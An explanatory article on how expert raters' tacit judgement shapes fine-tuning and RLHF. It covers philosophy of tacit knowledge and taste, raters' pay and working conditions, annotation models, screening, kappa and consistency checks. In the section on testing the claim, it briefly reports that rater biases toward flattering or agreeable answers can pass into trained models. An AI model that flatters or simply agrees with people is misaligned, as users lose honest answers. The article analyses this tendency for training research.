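# Expert feedback in fine-tuning and RLHF: how raters' tacit judgement shapes model behaviour

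## What expert feedback is and what makes judgement tacit

Expert feedback in language model training is the work that people skilled in a field do on a model's outputs. They write examples for the model to imitate, score its attempts, rank one attempt against another and correct drafts that fall short. Model developers hire writers, doctors, lawyers, designers and programmers to do this, and train their models on the results. An expert rater is anyone a developer hires for this work.

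Much of what experts know about good work is hard to put into words. An editor can tell a strong ending from a weak one fairly consistently and still struggle to explain how. Philosophers have written about this kind of knowledge since the 1940s, mostly calling it "tacit knowledge". It matters for training because the usual methods record what the rater did but make little use of the rater's reasons.

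### The stages of training

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous quantity of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, whether well or badly written, because its training text included both kinds.

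Suppose a developer wants the model to end short stories well, and hires a fiction editor. One story is about a woman selling her dead father's fishing boat, which he spent every trip bailing out. In ending A, she watches the boat go off on a trailer and reflects that she has finally forgiven him. In ending B, the buyer asks whether the boat leaks, and she tells him it never did.

The editor might write another ending herself. This is a demonstration, which the developer can use in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to reproduce demonstrations token by token. She might instead give ending B a score, such as six out of seven. She might rank B over A, which gives the developer a preference pair, meaning two outputs for one prompt and a record of which the rater judged better. Or she might correct ending A by cutting the reflection, so that the story stops with the trailer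 on the road. The developer can use the corrected text as a demonstration or pair it with the original as the preferred version.

A ranking does not show the model what to write, so developers put a second model in between. This reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Training on many preference pairs pushes the number for the chosen ending above the number for the rejected one, and afterwards the reward model can score endings that no editor has read. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes endings, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored highly. A penalty holds it near the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. (People also say "RLHF" loosely for everything from the preference pairs onwards.)

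The developer asks the editor to compare endings rather than write more of them because both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, as Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. No one can write human preferences down as a formula for a model to optimise, either. But a comparison yields only relative information. If the developer had shown the editor two bad endings, she would still have picked one, and her pick would have gone into the data as the better text. Training also discards a good deal of detail. Lambert reports that some early projects had raters mark the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, then trained the reward model only on which side had won.

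The method was developed on simulated robots and video games before it was applied to language. Reinforcement learning normally relies on a reward from the environment, such as the score in a game. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead had a person compare two short clips of the system's behaviour. They credited Wilson and colleagues (2012) with a very similar kind of query, and showed that the raters didn't need to understand the algorithm. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), people gave feedback on as little as 1% of the system's actions. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning to summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to the dataset's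 own reference summaries 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the same method for general instructions in InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, and it spread from there.

If a known reward generates the person's preferences, researchers can check the trained system against that reward. Without one, Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017, they can only look at the system's behaviour and evaluate it qualitatively. That limit applies to creative work such as story endings, which will never have a known reward to check against.

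### Knowing how, and being unable to tell

If you ask the editor why she chose ending B, she will probably say that A explains too much. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't work as a general rule. Next week she may choose an ending in which the narrator explains himself for a page, because that is in character. She can add an exception for talkative narrators, but she will soon need another. Even so, her choices may be consistent enough that a colleague who knows her work could predict most of them.

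The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic argument that rules cannot be the whole of a skill in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He was arguing against the view that an act is intelligent only because the person inwardly considers truths or rules while doing it. He imagined a clever chess player who gives a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can learn to recite them all and still play stupidly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, see that it fits, or know how to apply it. A further maxim about when to apply the others would not solve the problem, because he could apply that one well or badly too. If applying each maxim intelligently required considering another, no intelligent act could ever begin.

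Ryle rejected the reply that the skilled player knows the maxims "implicitly", calling it a shuffle. Someone could have all that implicit knowledge and still perform foolishly, so the reply does not close the gap between having the rules and using them.

In Ryle's account, people extract rules from the practice of those who already know how, and the rules then help learners. He wrote that "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." He allowed that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but he denied that the skilled person must consult such a statement or be able to produce it. Giving good advice takes additional abilities, which he listed as abstracting, expressing and impressing, and an excellent editor may have none of them. A developer who hires experts and then asks them to write the guidelines may therefore get poor guidelines.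 Ryle counted literary style among the things people know how to do, and wrote that experts in such disciplines "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it in their work.

Julia Tanney argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* that Ryle used "knowing how" and "knowing that" in a technical sense, to rebut one particular picture of intelligence. She objects that later philosophers often misread him as naming two types of knowledge and then argue over which is more basic. The editor's judgement can be tacit without a hidden store of unspoken facts in her head. It is enough that she chooses well and that a newcomer could not match her just by memorising her maxims.

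The most quoted line on tacit knowledge is from Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell." In an earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi argued that when we attend to a whole, we rely on particulars without attending to them. A cyclist keeps his balance through muscular adjustments he could not list, and he may be entirely wrong about how he does it. Attending to the particulars spoils the performance. For example, if we repeat the word "table" twenty times while concentrating on our lips and tongue, it loses its meaning for us.

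Polanyi saw the same structure in recognition, which is closer to what a rater does. Medical students learn symptoms from textbooks, but the knowledge is useless until they have practised at the bedside. The British police of his day built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features. A witness might know the face at a glance, but the composite served only as one clue among others.

Polanyi also had experimental evidence, which raises doubts about the written explanations collected from raters. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. So people can react to a feature that they misidentify when questioned. This experiment is very different from judging short stories, and Polanyi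 said that such experiments covered only a narrow part of the subject, but an editor who says "it explains too much" could be mistaken about her own choices in the same way.

A teacher who cannot state what she knows can still point at examples. Polanyi noticed that this leaves a gap that the pupil must bridge by an intelligent effort, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. Training a model on an editor's choices is a bet that a statistical procedure can bridge the same gap.

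### Unstated, bodily and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps it unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is merely unstated, and someone could describe it if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and individuals have it by taking part in the group's life.

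Collins came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, he explains that much of what the scientists failed to pass on was relational knowledge, which people keep secret or don't realise the other person needs. He holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do the same for collective knowledge, though he leaves open that some genius may manage it tomorrow. He gives the example of a master baker, much of whose work machines can do. Judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, however, depends on a society's sense of bread.

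The editor's judgement probably includes all of this. She may know that her magazine ran three stories about dead fathers last year, but not have mentioned it because nobody asked. She may hear a bad rhythm in a sentence before she can say where it is. She and other editors of her time also sense that the quiet closing epiphany is overused, though a reader in 1920 might have disagreed.

According to Collins, the types of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them. This makes it hard for developers to tell why editors cannot explain their choices. There may be no rule that captures those choices, or the instructions may just have lacked detail and the interviewer asked too few questions. A better interview would fix the second problem but do little for the first.

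Collins would not say that a machine has knowledge of any kind, because machines do not share our social life. Even if he is right, a model might still predict the choices of people who do share it. But his view suggests a limit, because groups revise their sense of what is acceptable, and a dataset of last year's choices does not reflect later revisions.

### Taste and the people who decide

A cyclist who makes a mistake falls off, but fiction has no such check. Judging it takes taste, which is the ability to tell better from worse work where the standard is the judgement of qualified people rather than a fixed test.

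David Hume's eighteenth-century essay *Of the Standard of Taste* begins with two commonsense views that conflict. People say there is no disputing about tastes, because a feeling refers to nothing outside itself and so cannot be wrong. Yet anyone who ranked the minor poet Ogilby equal to Milton would look ridiculous. Hume also observed that critics agree about words much more than about works. They all praise elegance and simplicity in writing, but they disagree about particular texts because they attach different meanings to those terms. Two editors could therefore accept the same list of criteria and rank the same stories differently.

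Hume defined the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of qualified judges. Such judges have good sense and delicacy, which is the ability to perceive small differences. They have also practised on the art in question, compared many works of different quality, and freed themselves of prejudice. Hume illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

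The story makes Hume's case look stronger than it is, because critics have no equivalent of emptying the cask to check who was right. Hume admitted that if the cask had stayed full, the two men's palates would have been just as fine, but harder to prove to bystanders. For literature, he relied on accepted models and on the admiration that great works keep for centuries. A developer cannot wait that long, since a typical contract for preference data might run for six weeks, by Lambert's account.

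Critics often complain that Hume argues in a circle, identifying good judges by their liking for good works and good works by the liking of good judges. He replied that a judge's qualifications are questions of fact. We can look for evidence that someone has long practice, or a grudge against the author, without first agreeing on which poems are best. That seems right as far as it goes, and employers screen editors in roughly this way. It works less well for delicacy, which is hard to test without already having some answers.

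In *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture*, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi (1997) argued that judges confer merit, whereas Hume thought they perceive merit that others miss. He distinguished the domain, which is the body of existing works and rules, from the field, which is the group of people entitled to decide what enters it. He repeated the claim that the field for modern art in the United States consists of some 10,000 people in Manhattan. On this view, Van Gogh's canvases became creative only when later artists, critics and collectors interpreted them by new criteria, and whether they had been creative all along is too metaphysical a question to be worth asking.

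The difference between the two accounts matters to a developer when experts agree and an outsider thinks they are all wrong. Hume can say that prejudice has misled a whole generation of critics and that time will correct them. Csikszentmihalyi can appeal only to a later field with different standards. His own research makes this awkward. The young women he followed at art school showed at least as much creative potential as the men, but twenty years later several of the men had achieved outstanding recognition and none of the women had. He concluded that external factors had held the women back. A model trained on that field's verdicts would have learned from its exclusion of women as well as from its judgement of paintings.

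Both accounts now appear in machine-learning research. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) follow Csikszentmihalyi in defining a creative domain as one where a field decides what a work is worth. Mathematics and software count as creative domains, since people decide which contributions to accept and which to honour. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) invoke Hume's joint verdict, using citations in place of the judges. They define scientific taste as the ability both to judge and to propose research ideas. For editors it is better to treat these as separate abilities, since a person with excellent taste may write dull endings.

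### Shared judgement, personal liking and error

Suppose a dozen editors compare the two endings of the boat story and nine choose B. If the nine would also agree on similar pairs, without having settled on a rule, they share a tacit judgement. Of the three who chose A, one simply likes stories that say what they mean. Hume thought preferences like hers innocent and beyond dispute. He wrote that a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard can correct any of these choices. Another editor chose A at the end of a long afternoon, after one quick reading, because the last sentence had a grand sound. She made a mistake by her own standards, since she would change her mind on a second reading. Hume wrote that a first perusal brings "a flutter or hurry of thought", and that florid beauties please at first but soon pall.

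All these choices are recorded in the same form. Collecting many of them helps up to a point, because individual preferences and random mistakes tend to cancel out. A bias that most raters share remains, and in the data it looks the same as agreement.

Spangher and colleagues write the separation as a sum:

$$P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + \epsilon(X)$$

Here P(X) is the preference for a text X. V is the part that a program can check, and A is the part that written criteria can capture. T is the articulability gap, the part of people's shared preferences that a trained model can predict but written criteria cannot. The last term, ε, covers personal preference and noise. The researchers say they have not shown that T is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense; they have only tried to rule out other explanations. An unwritten bias common to many raters would also appear in T, so they try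 to remove signals unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted a text.

### The claim to test

Preference training needs only the editor's choices. If a standard that nobody has put into words shapes those choices regularly enough, a model can learn to predict them, and then to write what she would choose. It can learn habits she would disown in the same way. Lambert notes that the opening of an answer can sway raters disproportionately, and that people favour answers that flatter them or agree with them. The criteria a developer thinks to give its raters often don't cover these tendencies, which pass easily into the finished model.

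The model may not learn the standard the editor is actually using. Ryle distinguished drill from training: a circus seal performs its tricks blindly, whereas a recruit who has learned to read maps can judge and correct his own performance. A model could predict the editor's choices very well and still be more like the seal. Suppose that in most of her pairs, the ending that explains too much is also the longer one. "Prefer the shorter ending" then fits the data about as well as her real standard does, and more pairs of the same kind will not distinguish the two. The developer needs her choices on pairs where the shorter ending explains too much and the longer one does not.

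## Choosing the raters and writing their instructions

Developers often find their experts through labour brokers such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit people, assign them to projects and pay them. Mercor was founded in 2023 to match engineers with technology companies, but changed its business when AI developers began asking for professionals who could produce training data. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an investigation by the journalist Josh Dzieza.

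### Who does the work

Mercor reports average pay of $105 an hour in CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, with listings from $50 for generalists who check search results to $350 for people who know psychiatry. Poets can earn up to $150, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A month later, Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, still found platforms recruiting at $100 or more. Most of these figures are advertised rates, the average is Mercor's own, and a high rate is worth less to raters if the work runs out.

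The screenwriter Robin Palmer spends 30 hours a week on creative writing projects for Mercor. She told CBS News that she judges a draft much as she would a student's, looking at whether the structure works, how the characters come across and whether the transitions are clunky. Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, describes her sessions in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. She uses cases from her own practice to question the model, sometimes as a patient and sometimes as a doctor. When an answer strikes her as misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one.

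Experts are not always asked to judge work in their own field. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a Hollywood writer recalls that the first task was to read a chatbot's conversation with a user about the user's private troubles, compare it with a "bible" of rules for the assistant, grade it from 1 to 5 and type a justification. The German journalist Bettina Blass did use her journalistic training, according to Al Jazeera's *يدربون من ينافسهم.. عندما يصبح الصحفيون وقودا لثورة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, but her main task was to teach a model the rules of news writing, such as putting the most important information first, which journalists have long been able to state as a rule.

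Some of what these people know never reaches the data. Chiao described a gut feeling that comes from sitting with a patient and seeing something beyond the history and lab values, but a rater working in a chat window has no patient to observe. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, thinks that about 70% of good social work lies in human contact. In the evenings she writes tasks for Mercor based on fictional case files, and a separate team reviews the model's answers, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei*.

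### How working conditions could change the ratings

Most complaints about the work come from workers, many of whom use assumed names. In Dzieza's investigation, one of them, Katya, a former journalist who lost her content marketing work to AI, describes writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours. Nobody told her whose model it was for or what it would do. Managers paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes to sign the contract and join a call, and she worked until she could not stay awake. The blog post *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* quotes another scene from the investigation, in which workers who could not find out how long the tasks would last swapped tips on staying awake.

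Victoria, a communications specialist, told the news site Bianet that the client on her project sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that took longer. The workforce tripled, and her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her last two weeks. The scoring criteria kept changing, team leaders rarely answered questions, and her colleagues worried that they would lose the job over one badly rated task.

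The brokers and some of their contractors give a more positive account. Contractors call the pay excellent in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), and a Mercor spokeswoman said that many experts feel a responsibility to put their knowledge into the models. Workers have also sued. Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, and Surge AI faces allegations of wage theft, according to Bianet.

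None of these accounts measures how conditions affect ratings, so the effects have to be inferred. A time limit probably does most harm to judgements that need a second reading. It would lead to more slips like that of the tired editor who chose ending A for its grand last sentence. An editor who fears a bad review has a reason to choose the ending she thinks the reviewer would choose, which would make the raters agree more without improving their judgement. If secrecy keeps her from knowing whether the model is meant for schoolchildren or for novelists, she has to imagine a reader, and another editor may imagine a different one.

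Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, and its spokeswoman said that it had caught some of them using AI to critique the AI. If such work goes undetected, a model's preferences enter the data under an expert's name.

### What a rater's answer counts as

Mercor once hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to make a model funnier. They wrote jokes and scoring criteria, but Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the project needed experts who knew how humour varies from place to place. Those experts would be the right choice if the aim was to predict what audiences in each place laugh at, but the comedians were the right choice if the aim was to make the model funny by the *Lampoon*'s standards.

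Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely decide what they are asking raters for. He separates three possible answers, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. The boat story can serve as an example. Nine of the dozen editors who compared its two endings chose the quiet ending B.

Under the extension model, the editors stand in for the developer's own staff, who don't have time to read every story. The developer should hire people who judge as its staff would, and can test candidates by comparing their answers with ones the staff have already given. If the staff prefer ending A, the nine editors got it wrong, and the developer has no reason to keep their choice. Disagreement among the editors is random error in estimating the staff's view, so recording the majority choice is usually enough.

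On the evidence model, the editors tell the developer something it doesn't already know. Suppose there is a fact about which ending is better. Then the developer should hire the people best placed to know it, and it can defend taking the majority by an old result of Condorcet's. If three editors each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. (Editors who learned the same rules from the same teachers will not make independent mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.)

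Ratings can also be evidence of what a community prefers. The developer then needs a representative sample of that community, or people who are unusually good at judging what it prefers. It should record how the raters split, for example that 75% chose response B, rather than only the winner, because the split is part of what it wanted to find out. Checking whether the raters agree with one another makes little sense here, since a divided community should produce divided ratings.

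On the authority model, the raters have a right to a say because they represent the people the system will affect. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. The developer should draw them at random from the population, which would leave few professional editors among them, and should accept their decision even when it thinks they are mistaken. Settling a split vote then becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is a common default, but it is harder to accept for a group that always loses than for people who sometimes win.

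Coyne would match the model of annotation to the question. Questions about a medication dose call for evidence about facts, while questions about offensiveness call for evidence about a community. Whether an AI system should take sides in a political controversy is a question that calls for authority. He assigns tone mainly to extension, because there is no correct tone and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks.

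Fiction does not fit that scheme well. A developer may decide how chatty its assistant should be, but it can hardly decide that a flat story is good. If Hume was right, editors recognise a standard that exists independently of the developer. If Csikszentmihalyi was right, their collective verdict is the standard, and the data should show any split in the field. (Pooling opposed camps into a single score creates other problems, which belong with reward models.) On either view, there is little point in paying for a poet's judgement and then discarding it whenever it differs from the staff's.

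Coyne calls this kind of mixture self-defeat. He allows one exception, when the developer wants whatever good judges would choose. The developer can then treat the raters as extensions of its own wishes, but it has to pick them for their judgement and not interfere with their answers.

### What the instructions leave open

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The instructions told raters to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, gave examples of each, and explained how to trade them off. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help with the task. The instructions ended by telling raters to use their best judgement.

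The first example task in those instructions was to write a story about a wise frog. The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues printed contains advice to favour clear language, follow the user's intention and mark down rambling, but nothing on what makes one frog story better than another, so the rater had to decide that herself. This situation was common, since open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the prompts in the comparison data.

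The researchers even changed the priorities they gave raters, from helpfulness first while collecting training data to truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A careful rater could have followed her instructions both times and given opposite answers on the same pair of responses.

Coyne points out that a rater told to look for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs cannot tell whether to apply company policy, her own sense of the words or her community's. Raters will guess differently, so the data will contain answers to several different questions. He calls this fragmentation and suggests, without testing the idea, that it may partly explain why raters often agree so little. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*: one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical,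 though each may apply her own reading consistently.

Longer instructions don't always help, because raters can fail to apply them, just as Ryle's chess player knew the maxims but couldn't apply them. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), four raters labelled conversations using detailed written definitions of each kind of harm. They still flagged death threats aimed at no identifiable target, and political criticism of public figures, without working through the steps in the definitions. They also filed conversations under a neighbouring category instead of applying the given definition. The researchers expected better training to reduce the surface errors, but thought it too expensive to retrain every group of raters each time the definitions changed.

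New raters with new guidelines can change many of a dataset's labels. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) relabelled prompts from an existing safety dataset, and 27.5% of them switched between harmful and harmless. The effect on a trained model was much smaller. With everything else held fixed, a classifier scored 0.811 when trained on the new labels and 0.800 when trained on the old ones, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

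### Screening for agreement

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared these answers with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, with a soft cutoff of six. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers made the final choice subjectively.

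The researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", so Coyne treats the project as a clear case of extension. He contrasts it with an Anthropic project from the same year, in which the researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model.

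Screening raters by agreement is partly quality control when the questions are factual, but for fiction it selects raters who share a particular taste. Suppose a researcher who dislikes stories that explain their endings tests raters on pairs she has judged herself. A careless editor will fail the test, but so will a good editor who likes a narrator to say what he means.

The editors who pass will also tend to agree with one another. If two editors each match the researcher on 75% of pairs, and their disagreements with her are independent, they will match each other on 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²). If she raises the cutoff so that those who pass each match her on 90%, they will match each other on 82%, even though no editor has become a better judge of fiction.

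The screened InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired an unscreened group from the same vendors, which agreed more often, at 77.3%. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The groups may have judged material of different difficulty, so these figures are not a controlled test of screening. Still, raters can reach respectable agreement without screening, and the researchers who set the standard did not agree with each other much more often than the raters they hired.

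The unscreened raters shared at least some of the screened group's preferences, since they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. This doesn't rule out that screening selected for a particular taste, because the difference between the two models was large and obvious, so comparing them was an easier test than choosing between two competent frog stories.

### What agreement measures

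Raw percentages flatter the raters, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above the level expected by chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two editors agree on 70 of 100 pairs, and each picks the first output half the time. By chance they would both pick the first on 25 pairs and both pick the second on 25, so $p_e$ is 0.50 and

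$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

The editors' agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. On the same assumption of 50% chance agreement, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45. This figure is rough because ties would change the level of chance agreement.

Now suppose both editors, out of laziness, pick the first output 80% of the time. They would agree by chance on 68 of the 100 pairs (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so the same 70 agreements give a kappa of only 0.06. Nearly all of that agreement could come from a shared habit that has nothing to do with the stories. Kappa corrects for this habit because its estimate of chance agreement uses how often each editor picks the first output. It would not correct for a shared preference for longer endings if the longer ending came first half the time.

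Kappa also doesn't explain the 30 disagreements, which may come from differences in taste or from careless reading. If the developer confuses the two, it will either drop good editors for having different tastes or keep careless mistakes as if they were real preferences.

### Asking the same question twice

The developer can tell the two apart by showing each editor some of her earlier pairs again. Suppose an editor has a settled preference on each pair but slips with probability $p$. Her two answers to a repeated pair will differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. Two editors who have the same preferences and slip equally often will disagree at that rate too. So if each editor reverses herself on 30% of the repeats, carelessness alone could account for the 30 disagreements. If each reverses herself on only 5%, most of the disagreements must have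 another cause, probably a difference in taste or in how they read the instructions.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, though so few will give only a rough estimate of the rater's consistency. They calculate that 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 job. An editor may well remember a good ending after 20 other items, so for fiction it is safer to wait one to two weeks, as they suggest for their most thorough version. The developer should also swap the order of the two endings in the repeat, so that a rater who always picks the first one gives inconsistent answers.

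Repeated items will not reveal that an editor is consistently applying the wrong standard. If she takes "engaging" to mean "full of incident", her ratings will still be consistent, and she will pass every time. To catch this kind of error, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria.

Some raters have no settled preference. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first rater had no real opinion. They suggest the second formed an opinion each time from whichever consideration came to mind, seeing the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Of 44 such cases, they attributed 25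 to the rater having no real opinion and 14 to the rater forming one on the spot. All 44 were chosen because the scores had moved by at least 15 points, so they can't be used to estimate how often raters waver, and the sorting depends on the researchers' interpretation of each case.

This third possibility is a problem when raters judge matters of taste. An editor who changes her mind about which of two good endings is better may be weighing real merits in each. A strict consistency rule would remove those pairs and leave the easy ones.

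### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues claim in the same paper that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The figure comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100, and it is not based on repeated questions.

The researchers instead used three language models to sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels all three agreed on. For each rater and theme with at least five rated prompts, they measured how much the rater's scores varied within the theme, then divided this by the variation expected in random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 meant that the rater gave similar scores to prompts on that theme, and they counted a high ratio as inconsistency. They then repeatedly drew panels of five raters from the whole group, from the more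 consistent half and from the less consistent half, and called a prompt harmful when most of the panel scored it above 50.

The consistent panels gave a different label from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and the inconsistent panels did so on 11. The paper does not state how many prompts the 18.6% is based on. If the figure covers only the 17 prompts, there were about 91 in total. If it adds the two counts together, there were about 150, and dropping the inconsistent raters changed the label on only about 11% of them. The headline describes the first calculation, but the counts fit either one.

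A more serious weakness is that the measure can count careful judgement as inconsistency. A theme such as self-harm includes both worried questions and requests for methods. A rater who scores these very differently may be more careful than one who gives everything on the subject a 90, but the measure counts only the second as consistent. That could help explain why the consistent half scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read the gap as evidence that inconsistent raters err towards permissiveness, which may also be true.

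The raters in *PluriHarms* (2026) were all in the United States and judged prompts in English rather than model outputs, so the percentage should not be applied to editors judging stories. But with editors too, a consistency filter can change how strict the labels are as well as reduce noise. Dropping the inconsistent half of the *PluriHarms* raters makes the labels stricter, whether or not the developer wants that. A questionnaire could not have identified the inconsistent raters beforehand, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained very little of the difference between raters. *PluriHarms* leaves open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

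## Choosing what experts do: score, rank, comment or revise

The developer has to decide what to ask the editor to do with the two endings of the boat story. She could score each ending out of ten, pick the better one, write down what is wrong with ending A, or cut the reflection herself. She would use the same judgement for each task, but the tasks take very different amounts of her time and record different parts of that judgement.

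### What each form records

A score can show that two pieces of writing are both bad, which a ranking cannot. But people use scales differently. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) asked professional writers to score AI-generated paragraphs from 1 to 10. One writer's median score was 7 and another's was 2. The researchers rescaled the scores so that every writer had the same average and spread, which is reasonable only if the writers saw paragraphs of similar quality.

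Ranking avoids this problem because the editor compares the endings with each other rather than with a scale in her head. But each choice yields a single bit of information, and only about endings the model has already written, so it doesn't show what a better ending would look like.

That one bit also has to cover every difference between the two outputs. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers ranked AI-generated posters, logos and other graphics on nine criteria, including typography, colour harmony and visual hierarchy. One poster may have the layout the client wanted but the wrong colours, while another has the right colours but poor typography. An overall verdict doesn't record which fault decided the choice. It also combines criteria that designers agree on with ones they don't. In *TASTE*, typography and spatial accuracy carried about twice as much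 shared signal as colour harmony.

A ranking also leaves out how much better the winner was. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method using only rankings can always find the model a developer would prefer. Suppose one model gives the better medical answer and another writes the better birthday poem. Two developers could agree on both comparisons and still want different models, because one cares more about medicine and the other about poems. Their rankings would be identical, so a method using only rankings would have to pick the same model for both, and one developer would not get the model they wanted.

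Whitfill and Slocum's remedy was to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and raters said that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts favoured the preferred answer about as often as one trained on rankings (51.6% against 51.1%), but did better when the researchers weighted each pair by its price (56.7% against 52.8%). It did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style (55.6% against 66.7%). This matters for anyone training a model to write fiction, because most people would pay little for a better-written sentence in a chatbot's answer. Training on prices set by ordinary users could therefore worsen the prose style that the developer hired an editor to improve.

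People also agree less about the strength of a preference than about its direction. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), people comparing interface designs picked the same winner 62.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.25. On a four-way scale that also recorded strength, they gave the same answer 38.6% of the time, and kappa fell to 0.11, partly because they had different thresholds for calling a preference "strong".

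An expert can use a comment to name a fault that both endings share, or a revision to show an ending that the model would never have written. A revision can serve as a demonstration or as half of a preference pair. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that the amount of editing can also serve as a score to minimise, since a better draft should need less of it.

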